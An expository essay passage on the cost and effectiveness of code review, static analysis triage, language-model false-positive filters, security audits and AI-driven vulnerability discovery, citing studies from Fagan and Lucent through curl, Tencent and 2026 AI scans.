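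The best-known limits on reading speed come from SmartBear, a company that sells a code review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes SmartBear's study at Cisco, where 50 developers used the tool for ten months to review 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews. SmartBear recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, reading no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. In a blog post about the full study, Conley quotes its finding that in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average.

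The study was observational, so other differences between fast and slow reviews could explain the result. A large change may consist mostly of renamed variables, which are quick to read and rarely wrong. Code with many defects also takes longer to review, because the reviewer has to stop and describe each one. SmartBear counted any change that a review prompted as a defect, so its figures include style changes.

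Counting defects per line also makes reviews of large changes look worse than they are. SmartBear says to expect about 15 defects an hour. At that rate, a reviewer who spends an hour on a 200-line change finds 75 defects per thousand lines, but one who spends an hour on a 1,000-line change finds only 15 per thousand, despite being equally productive. Conley doubts that the rate is steady, since one would expect it to depend on the reviewer's experience and the quality of the code.

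AgileConnection's argument for a one-hour limit is also faulty. It derives the limit from two rules, that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour, but a reviewer who follows both needs at least an hour for 400 lines. The better argument is that concentration fades. Fagan had already limited meetings to two hours, with no more than two a day, because teams found fewer errors after two hours but recovered after a different activity. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times SmartBear's maximum, although a few very large ones may have raised the average.

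*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence that speed matters. It analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, a method in which they record their own working time and defects. Slower reviews found a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis accounted for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two thirds of design defects and more than half of code defects. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, gives shares of 53% for design defects and 62% for code defects.

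These developers reviewed their own work. They knew what the code was supposed to do, which a colleague would have to work out, but they could also repeat the misunderstanding that had caused a defect. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

| Setting | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code | 125 preparing, 150 in the meeting | about two thirds, including the design inspection |
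| Fagan, business program | 709 preparing, 539 in the meeting | 82%, including the design inspection |
| Kemerer and Paulk, developers' own code | 200 or less | more than half |
| AgileConnection, Cisco | 500 at most (advice) | unknown |

The team that found the highest share of defects read faster than SmartBear's maximum. A simple business program is presumably easier to follow than part of an operating system, so 200 lines an hour is a reasonable default for planning rather than a strict rule.

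### Do more reviewers find more?

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues tested different team sizes at the telephone equipment company Lucent, where developers were writing a compiler in C++. Whenever a developer finished a piece of code, usually about 300 lines, a researcher randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and whether to hold one inspection or two by separate teams. If there were two, the developer sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team met. The project held 88 inspections over 18 months.

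Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams didn't help either. Larger teams did not cause longer delays, although the researchers had expected their meetings to be harder to schedule. The wait from request to meeting was typically about ten working days. Making repairs between two inspections by teams of two doubled the wait to 20 days, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after four inspections.

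For every thousand lines, the median inspection took 22 person-hours and found 12 defects, or nearly two person-hours per defect. Lucent's usual inspections, with at least four people, took more time. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on this research, gives 20 person-hours for every 300 to 350 lines. That is about 60 per thousand lines, almost exactly Fagan's rate. A release of Lucent's telephone-switch software, with half a million new or changed lines, needed about 1,500 inspections, or 30,000 person-hours.

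Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling. Reviewers on larger teams each found as many defects while preparing as those on smaller teams, and two reviewers rarely found the same one, so four should have found about twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that, at their meetings, larger teams dismissed more of the issues people raised, perhaps including some real defects. Chance may also have contributed, since this comparison is between 13 inspections and 26. The researchers didn't know how many defects the code contained, so differences in the code could have hidden a moderate advantage for larger teams. The experiment is a good reason not to expect four reviewers to find twice as many defects as two, but it doesn't prove that the extra two are useless.

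The choice of reviewers mattered more than their number. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined why inspections differ so much. According to the slides, the number and arrangement of teams explained about 2% of the variation in defects found, while the code and the people reviewing it explained about 50%.

The meeting may not be necessary. At Lucent, 30% of the defects first came up in the meeting, although an earlier study of 50 design inspections had put the figure at about 5%. In later experiments with requirements documents, people who spent a second session reading alone found more defects than people who met, though they also raised more false alarms. An industrial study of 3,000 inspections found that those without meetings were just as effective. Lawrence Votta, one of the Lucent researchers, recommended using only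 the author and one reviewer because meetings were so hard to schedule (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016, *A security perspective on code review*).

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a 1,000-line change contains 20 defects and the first reviewer finds half of them. At 200 lines an hour, the review takes five hours, preferably in several sittings, and leaves ten defects.

A second reviewer also finds half of the 20 defects. If the two reviewers are independent, the defects that the first missed are no harder for the second to find than the others. The second then finds five of the ten that the first found and five of the ten that the first missed, so together they find 15. It would take five such reviewers to leave less than one defect on average.

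Some real defects are easier to see than others. Suppose ten of the 20 are easy and ten are hard, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each easy one and a 10% chance of spotting each hard one. One reviewer still finds ten on average, nine easy and one hard. Two reviewers find an average of 9.9 easy defects and 1.9 hard ones, or 11.8 in total.

| Reviewer | New defects | Total found | Hours per new defect |
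|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Second, if independent | 5 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Second, with easy and hard defects | 1.8 | 11.8 | 2.8 |

Finding 15 defects now takes seven reviewers instead of two. When reviewers all notice the same things, finding the remaining defects by adding more reviewers takes a lot of effort.

Overlap can also make reviewers underestimate how many defects remain. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, estimates the total number of defects by multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of defects both found. With independent reviewers it gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, which is correct. When some defects are easy to find and others hard, both reviewers find the same 8.2 on average, so the estimate is 100 / 8.2 = 12.2. Having found 11.8 defects between them, the reviewers would think almost none remained, when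 8.2 did. The Lucent researchers tried capture-recapture and gave it up, partly because reviewers often had no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero.

A second reviewer is more useful if they notice different things from the first. An AI reviewer may do this. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of a set of bugs chosen so that human reviewers had caught half. Together, the AI and human reviewers caught 82.1%, close to the 86% expected if their detections were independent. Giving a human reviewer a different question to answer can also change what they notice, as experiments on security show.

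### Finding vulnerabilities

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) notes that the web security foundation OWASP calls secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. How well it works depends heavily on what reviewers are looking for.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to review a small web application for security. None of the developers found all seven known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may just have been more willing to report a possible problem.

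Without mentioning security, Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' vacations. One version of the change pasted an employee number directly into a database query. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database treats as part of the command. The other version accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug.

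Of the 80 people given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it, but only 14 of the 66 given code with the unchecked quantity found that flaw. (The paper's text gives this as 18%, but it is 21%.) The two flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognizable pattern. Of all 146 people, 76 found the ordinary bug. This is a useful check on the estimate that reviewers find about half of defects, because the researchers knew exactly which defects were in the code.

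The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and asked those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not. Some had found the ordinary bug and thought it was the vulnerability.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether mentioning security from the start helps reviewers. They gave 150 people a code change with two flaws. One put sensitive information into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm known to be broken. Some participants received no special instructions, and others were told that the researchers were interested in security.

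| Vulnerability | Without a prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Sensitive error message (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Broken cryptography (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 figures with a prompt include people who had found the flaw before the warning, while the 2022 figures compare separate groups.

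In the 2022 study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found 12% of the vulnerabilities without a prompt and 54% with one. That is about four and a half times as many, a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. They describe prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

Two other groups also received a security checklist. It made no measurable difference, even when it had only seven items, all relevant to the change. In the Lucent group's experiments with requirements documents, reviewers with a checklist likewise found no more defects than reviewers with no guidance. But reviewers who followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect found more defects of that class and just as many of the others.

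Prompting reviewers to look for security flaws can redirect their attention, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. Unprompted reviewers who missed the sensitive error message most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed the broken cryptography mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. One participant had assumed there would be a separate security assessment, an assumption that is dangerous if the assessors expect reviewers to have caught the simple flaws.

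The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with little at stake, so they might do better at work. But every change in these experiments contained a vulnerability. Most changes at work don't, and a reviewer who has found nothing in the last hundred may look less carefully at the next. According to Braz and colleagues, Di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were about security.

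### Everyday review

Most organizations have replaced inspections with a lighter form of review, in which one or two colleagues read each change, usually a small one, in a web tool when they have time. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reported that the median change at Google was 24 lines and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Most changes had only one reviewer. A typical change there is well within SmartBear's limits, and the wait is far shorter than Lucent's ten working days.

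Finding defects was the leading reason for reviewing code in a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers, described in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). But when Bacchelli and Bird examined review comments at Microsoft, most were about style, minor improvements and what the code was meant to do. Czerwonka and colleagues, also studying Microsoft, concluded that reviews there rarely caught deep errors in logic. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites both studies in arguing that AI agents should take over the job. AI reviewers do seem to comment on different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 43.3% of one tool's comments were about functional defects.

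Of the issues recorded at Lucent's inspection meetings in the 1990s, 18% were defects that affected how the program worked, 60% led to changes for readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Porter and colleagues suggested leaving more of the style issues to automated tools so that reviewers could spend their time on defects.

Comments about readability are useful because the next person to check or change the code will have to understand it. Reviews also spread knowledge, which the Microsoft studies found to be one of the main benefits. The reviewer learns how an unfamiliar part of the system works, and the author learns about conventions and pitfalls from someone who has met them before. Counting all of a reviewer's hours as time spent finding defects therefore overstates how long each defect took to find.

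Some of the benefit of code review may come before the reviewer reads anything. In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, authors added notes explaining their changes, and reviewers then found hardly any defects. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and found that reviewers often disputed the notes and raised problems elsewhere in the code, which suggests that they weren't checking only what the author pointed out. It concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while preparing to explain their changes, though these authors may also have been more careful to begin with.

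## How much work do automatic bug finders leave to people?

Static analyzers can scan millions of lines overnight, but people still have to decide which warnings are real. At Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, checking one warning takes 10 to 20 minutes, and at least three quarters of the warnings are false. Checking them all is still little work compared with writing the program. The harder problem is that developers who keep seeing false alarms stop reading the warnings, including the real ones.

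### Why analyzers raise false alarms

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can detect defects correctly in every program, so an analyzer works on a simplified picture of the program. For example, it may record that a piece of text came from a user but not what the text was.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs of which about half contain a deliberate vulnerability. Shortened, it looks like this:

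```
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");    // fixed text
map.put("keyB", param);        // text from the user
String bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The last line runs a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analyzers, both warn that a user could inject a command of their own. They are wrong, because the program stores the user's text under `keyB` but reads `keyA`. Changing one letter in the third line would make the warning correct. An analyzer's results on the two versions depend on how it treats the map:

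| Treatment of the map | Program reads `keyA` (safe) | Program reads `keyB` (vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|
| One user value makes everything in it suspect | False alarm | Correct warning |
| Nothing in it is suspect | Correctly silent | Missed vulnerability |
| Each key is tracked separately | Correctly silent | Correct warning |

Tracking each key takes more time and memory, which adds up over millions of lines of code. It also fails when the program computes the key while running. The analyzer must then either treat the key as possibly `keyB` and risk a false alarm, or rule out `keyB` and risk missing a vulnerability.

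A person can dismiss this warning in seconds because all the evidence is in four lines. Warnings about real code usually take longer to dismiss. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning from the analyzer Infer that the web server nginx might copy too much text into a buffer. The buffer holds 2,048 bytes, and the text comes from a fixed table whose longest entry is six bytes long, but Infer had put no upper limit on the length. To see that the warning is false, a developer has to find both the table and the buffer's declaration, and neither is on the line that Infer reported.

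Toolmakers choose whether to risk missed defects or false alarms. The developers of Coverity, a commercial analyzer, preferred to miss defects. They would skip functions or entire files that were too hard to analyze or caused too many false alarms, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010). Facebook (now Meta) accepts more false alarms where a missed defect could expose its users' data, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019).

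### When developers stop reading

Coverity's customers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false. Real defects got lost among the false warnings, so customers trusted the tool less and dismissed complicated real defects too. Bessey and colleagues aimed to keep false warnings below 20% in established checks. The first few warnings mattered most, since three false ones in a row could put people off the tool.

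Users also called many correct warnings false. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Because customers tended to reject any warning they didn't understand, Coverity dropped some analyses that were hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, although they were not too difficult to find.

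Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). This includes correct warnings that developers don't understand and so don't act on, but excludes mistaken ones that prompt a useful clean-up. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for each check in Tricorder, which shows warnings during code review, but none for checks that stop code from compiling.

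Under this measure, better wording can make a check more accurate. One of Google's checks covered a function that accepts only `%s` as a placeholder for text. About once a week, a developer complained that a correct warning was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team added the rule about `%s` to the message.

A low rate of effective false positives doesn't show how many defects a tool misses. Google's widely used checks are relatively simple and don't trace data through long chains of functions. Distefano and colleagues looked at fixes at Facebook in 2017 and found that, for some important kinds of defect, including security issues, over half the fixes involved more than one function. Checks limited to a single function would have missed those defects.

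Developers may also leave a real defect alone because it isn't worth fixing. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyzer. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

Facebook got very different results from Infer depending on when developers saw its warnings. At first Infer ran overnight on the whole Android app, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. When Infer began commenting on changes during code review, they fixed over 70% of its warnings. The analysis and the false-positive rate, which the team believed was under 20%, were the same in both cases. Developers explained that an overnight warning interrupted other work and often concerned code they had nothing to do with. During review, they were already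 thinking about the code.

However, the overnight list covered code that was already in the app and had survived testing and use, while the review comments covered new changes. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the defects rather than the timing of the warnings. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in.

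*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers who had used such tools. Nineteen complained that the results didn't properly explain the problem or what to do about it. Seventeen had trouble customizing the tools, 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work, and 14 criticized the output, including its volume and false alarms. Most of the developers worked at one large company, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the interviews suggest that removing the false alarms would not be enough to make developers use the tools.

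### A triage budget

Suppose an analyzer produces 200 warnings for a program of 100,000 lines. The true number depends heavily on the tool and its settings, but it doesn't affect the cost per real defect. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, describe how Tencent checks its warnings. A developer spends about ten minutes on each one, and a second person spends another ten on each one that the developer judged false. If both always judge correctly, the costs are:

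| Share of warnings that are real | Real defects | Person-hours | Minutes per real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Coverity's target) | 160 | 40 | 15 |
| 24% (Tencent's sample) | 48 | 59 | 73 |
| 10% | 20 | 63 | 190 |
| 5% | 10 | 65 | 390 |

Tencent's sample contained 105 real defects and 328 false alarms. The researchers had discarded many other warnings, often because the surrounding code was missing. With those included, fewer than 10% of the warnings were real. Earlier studies cited by Du and colleagues found that in large projects such as the Linux kernel, fewer than 5% of warnings about one common kind of defect were real.

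Even 65 hours is less than 0.1% of the 88,000 person-hours that the COCOMO II model predicts for an average program of this size. But inspections at Lucent took nearly two person-hours per defect, so on these assumptions an analyzer takes less time per defect only if at least one warning in six is real. An inspector may also notice that the code does the wrong job, while an analyzer finds only the patterns it checks for.

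### Language models as filters

Language models can do much of this triage for a few cents per warning, but they also dismiss real defects. Du and colleagues tested four models on the 433 warnings in Tencent's sample, from its advertising software. When simply asked to judge each warning, Claude Opus 4 dismissed only 26% of the false alarms. The best method, LLM4PFA, used static analysis to extract the conditions for reaching the suspicious line, then had the model check whether they could all be true at once. Depending on the model, it dismissed 94–98% of the false alarms, for at most 12 cents per warning. But it also dismissed 12–25% of the real defects, and companies expect such a filter to dismiss no more than 10%.

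Newer models have not solved this problem. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), filters that left the decision to GPT-5.5 dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs among 200 warnings about Android device drivers.

In one of the bugs, the code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-element array. The check is not enough, because the value is a 64-bit number that the program later stores in 32 bits. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, then becomes 17 when the program shortens it, and the loop writes past the end of the array. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug. At Tencent, the models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, but a convincing explanation of why this code was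 safe would have misled the reader.

Li and colleagues therefore built EVIDENT, in which the model instead writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code for analysis. Frama-C/Eva, a conventional analyzer, then tries to show that no input can cause the error. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva succeeds. It also checks that the model hasn't hidden a bug by restricting the input, for example to values between 0 and 16. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. That is a good result, but with only 40 bugs tested, the true rate of dismissing bugs could still be as high as about 7%.

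Applied to the 200 warnings in the triage budget, 48 of them real, these results give:

| Filter | Warnings left | Real defects lost | Person-hours | Minutes per real defect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 59 | 73 |
| Model decides (Du and colleagues, Claude Opus 4) | 51 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Analyzer decides (Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5) | 103 | 0 | 26 | 33 |

The table illustrates the choice but can't be used to rank the methods, because the rates come from different kinds of code. Letting the model dismiss warnings saves 49 hours but misses six defects. To find them, people would have to read all 149 dismissed warnings, which would take about eight hours per defect. That may be too much work for a minor fault in an advertising system, but it is little work for a vulnerability in an operating system.

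Models identify more false alarms when they can explore the code. Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4 on C and C++ warnings from after its training cutoff. It identified 36.4% of the false alarms from a single prompt, and 95.5% when it worked as an agent that could move between files.

Improving the analyzer's rules can remove a whole group of false alarms at once. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that rewritten rules for Java removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept seven of eight real vulnerabilities. Eight vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often the rewritten rules would miss a real one.

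Chen and colleagues also tried to trigger each defect that their filter judged real. A report with an input that triggers the defect is much easier to check than a bare warning. On 187 warnings with known answers, the filter rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. They then applied both steps to 45,440 warnings from five analyzers in 200 popular open-source projects, and triggered 104 defects. That is one for every 437 warnings, though some of the others may be real but hard to trigger. The projects' maintainers had responded to 26 of the 104 and confirmed 24.

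### AI-written reports at curl

Open-source maintainers also have to triage reports from strangers, and they can't adjust the tools those strangers use. In 2019, the curl project, which makes a widely used program and library for transferring data, started paying rewards for vulnerability reports. Language models later made it easy to write a plausible report about a vulnerability that didn't exist.

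In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog that about 20% of that year's reports appeared to be "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four people worked on each report, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours each. Even at half an hour each, the team spent 30 to 40 person-hours for every real vulnerability. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were real, the same effort per report would have meant at most about 13 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

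The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for worthless reports. By then AI had also begun to produce useful ones. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a long list of possible defects found with AI-based analyzers, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs.

By spring 2026 Stenberg was getting less slop but many more reports overall, and a lot of them were good. He was spending hours a day on the reports. The team can close a false report once someone has refuted it, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, a test and a public advisory.

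## What does a professional security audit cost, and what does it find?

A security audit usually takes two to ten weeks of specialists' time. For an open-source project, it costs very roughly $100,000 and finds about ten weaknesses, of which perhaps three are of medium severity or worse. Auditors can't read all of a large program in that time, and people have later found many vulnerabilities in code that had already been audited. AI systems now find vulnerabilities for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, but people still have to confirm and fix them.

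### From scoping to fix review

In September 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits audited curl, a data-transfer program. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source software, organized this one with grant money.

Amir Montazery, who runs OSTIF, said in a 2026 talk that funders usually choose which project to audit, and that limited money typically restricts the audit to the riskiest code. Before the audit starts, someone must also compare proposals and arrange contracts, which is hard for volunteers whose project may not have a bank account.

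The curl audit had a budget of 380 hours, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The auditors wrote a threat model (an account of who might attack the program and how), assessed curl's tests and reviewed its code. Two engineers worked in parallel for most of the time and met regularly with curl's security team.

The client then gets a report. Trail of Bits' *Anatomy of a Report* describes two ratings for each finding, one for how much damage an attacker could do and one for how hard the attack would be. A moderate flaw that anyone can exploit may be more urgent than a critical one that is hard to exploit. Each finding also comes with an attack scenario, an immediate fix and a longer-term change to prevent similar flaws. The client may fix a flaw or accept the risk, and the auditors test any fixes and add the results to the report.

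Trail of Bits prints the number of person-weeks on the cover of its audit reports and considers it the most important number for judging the findings. It matters just as much when an audit finds nothing serious, because the client has bought a fixed amount of searching.

### Lines and dollars

Trail of Bits' *Application Security* lists 551 person-weeks over 97 public audits, an average of 5.7 person-weeks per audit. Few published audits give effort, code size and price together, so some of the costs below are averages over whole programmes.

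| Audit | Person-weeks | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, 2022 | 9.5 | 14, of which 2 high and 5 low severity | unknown |
| curl's HTTP/3 code, 2023 | 4 | 2, both informational | unknown |
| Average OSTIF audit, 2025 | unknown | 10 with security impact | $56,000–117,000 |
| Average audit for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) | unknown | 3 of medium severity or worse | $91,000 |

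Trail of Bits' *cURL* (2022) reports the 2022 findings and rates the other seven as informational or undetermined. Stenberg counts two actual vulnerabilities, one of which was found by a fuzzer the auditors had left running after they finished their report.

curl had 150,000 lines of code, including comments, so the auditors had one person-day for every 3,200 lines, or an hour for every 395. A careful reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would have needed 750 hours to read everything once, twice the whole budget. The COCOMO II model predicts about 935 person-months to write an average program of this size. At 2.5 person-months, the audit took 0.3% of that effort, far less than ordinary testing.

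The price of an audit has to be estimated from total spending. OSTIF spent $2.8 million on auditing and administration in 2025 (OSTIF, 2026). By its own count, it published 24 audits with 231 findings that year and worked for almost 50 projects. An audit therefore cost about $117,000 if all the money went on the published audits, or $56,000 if it was spread over 50 projects. OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) reports an investment of over $3 million for the CNCF, which supports cloud software. OSTIF has audited 33 of the CNCF's projects.

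If OSTIF's audits take about as long as the average Trail of Bits audit, a person-week costs $10,000 to $20,000. The curl audit would then have cost $95,000 to $190,000, or $0.60 to $1.30 a line. This estimate is rough, but it is based on what a buyer spent, whereas price lists on security firms' websites are partly advertising.

OSTIF (2025) says that finding a vulnerability in its audits costs "a few thousand dollars". Its 2025 figures work out at $12,000 per finding, although that money also paid for fixes, tests and administration. Montazery says OSTIF's auditors spent more than 20,000 hours over ten years and found more than 800 vulnerabilities, which is about 25 hours each. For curl, the figure was 190 hours per vulnerability. Vulnerabilities take longer to find in code that many people have already searched.

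### Vulnerabilities that audits missed

The security firm Cure53 audited curl in 2016. Over the next six years, people reported 71 more vulnerabilities, 42 of which had been in the code when Cure53 examined it. The figure of 42 is a minimum because it includes only flaws found by 2022.

While the 2022 audit was under way, other people reported three vulnerabilities that the auditors had not found. Stenberg, who was delighted with the audit, cited these reports to show how hard security is. He also took the small number of findings as a sign that much of curl's code was well written, which is reasonable, but the code still contained flaws that people could find.

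An audit can be useful without finding any vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *cURL HTTP3* (2023) lists only two findings, both about fuzzing. One was that OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, had been covering much less of curl's code than before, and nothing had alerted the project.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each vulnerability they report, so the software's owner pays nothing for a search that fails. Google (2026) paid $25,000 for one critical flaw in its Chrome browser. According to longform.social, Google fixed 429 flaws for Chrome 149, including 58 reported by outsiders, and had so far awarded those outsiders $209,000. That is about $3,600 per flaw they reported, or about a third of the cost of a finding in an OSTIF audit.

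The comparison understates the effort behind bounties, because the price excludes the hours of people who found nothing and the owner's time spent on false reports. A bounty also produces no record of which code people examined, so a month without reports may mean that the code is sound or that nobody looked.

AI has made bounties harder to run. By March 2026 Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google changed its bounty terms to favour flaws that its own tools had not found.

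### What the DARPA contest cost

In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organizers had planted vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities in 63 challenges and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities.

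DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, and compares this with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost per vulnerability was about $5,000, which is the total bill for computing and language models, $359,000, divided by the 72 distinct vulnerabilities. The cost per task is lower because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts an input that triggers a flaw and a patch for the same flaw as two successes, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Running one team's system instead of all seven would have cost less, but might have found fewer flaws.

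These figures leave out the cost of building the systems. Still, the teams analyzed 54 million lines for less than a cent a line.

### Browsers and operating systems in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected organizations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was used to search for vulnerabilities. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, starting with the highest-rated, and ran the program to test suspected bugs. A final copy dismissed reports that were wrong or trivial.

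One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD compared two 32-bit packet numbers by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker chose a number about 2³¹ away from the expected range, the subtraction overflowed, much like the addition in `midpoint`. OpenBSD then treated the number as both before a gap in the data and after the last data received. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

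The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

| Search | Result | Cost of running the AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, April 2026 | several dozen findings | under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg video software, April 2026 | several important vulnerabilities | about $10,000 |
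| Firefox 150, April 2026 | 271 security bugs, 180 of them high severity | unknown |
| Chrome 149 and 150, mid-2026 | 1,072 security bugs fixed, including some that people reported | unknown |
| Linux kernel, November 2026 | 948 vulnerabilities that give an ordinary user full control | $1.2 million |

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that searched Linux for flaws, built attacks to confirm them and wrote patches. The system identified 1,724 flaws in all, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws that gave root access. The kernel has more than 30 million lines, so the search cost about four cents a line, perhaps a twentieth of the price of a human audit. These costs exclude the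 work of the kernel's maintainers, who have to decide whether to accept the patches.

### Confirming and fixing

Firefox's developers usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but fixed 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Even one week of work from each would total 100 person-weeks, about ten times the effort of the 2022 curl audit.

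AI does some of this work too. Chrome's developers used to spend five minutes to half an hour or more triaging each report. Google estimates that automated triage now saves them hundreds of hours a month, and AI drafts fixes for most vulnerabilities. But people still check much of its output. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme for open-source projects, Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every finding before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produced so many false positives.

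The share of findings that are real depends partly on how "real" is defined. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the findings it rated high or critical and confirmed more than 90% as true positives, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. VulnCheck, a security vendor, doubted this rate because Anthropic's public list later contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

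Both could be right, as an example from curl shows. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a November 2026 email in which Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that 41 of them, or 91%, were real problems, but classed 36 of those as ordinary bugs and only five as vulnerabilities. They had recently become stricter about what they called a vulnerability. Eleven of the problems still had no fix when Stenberg wrote, and the suggested patches usually needed more work.

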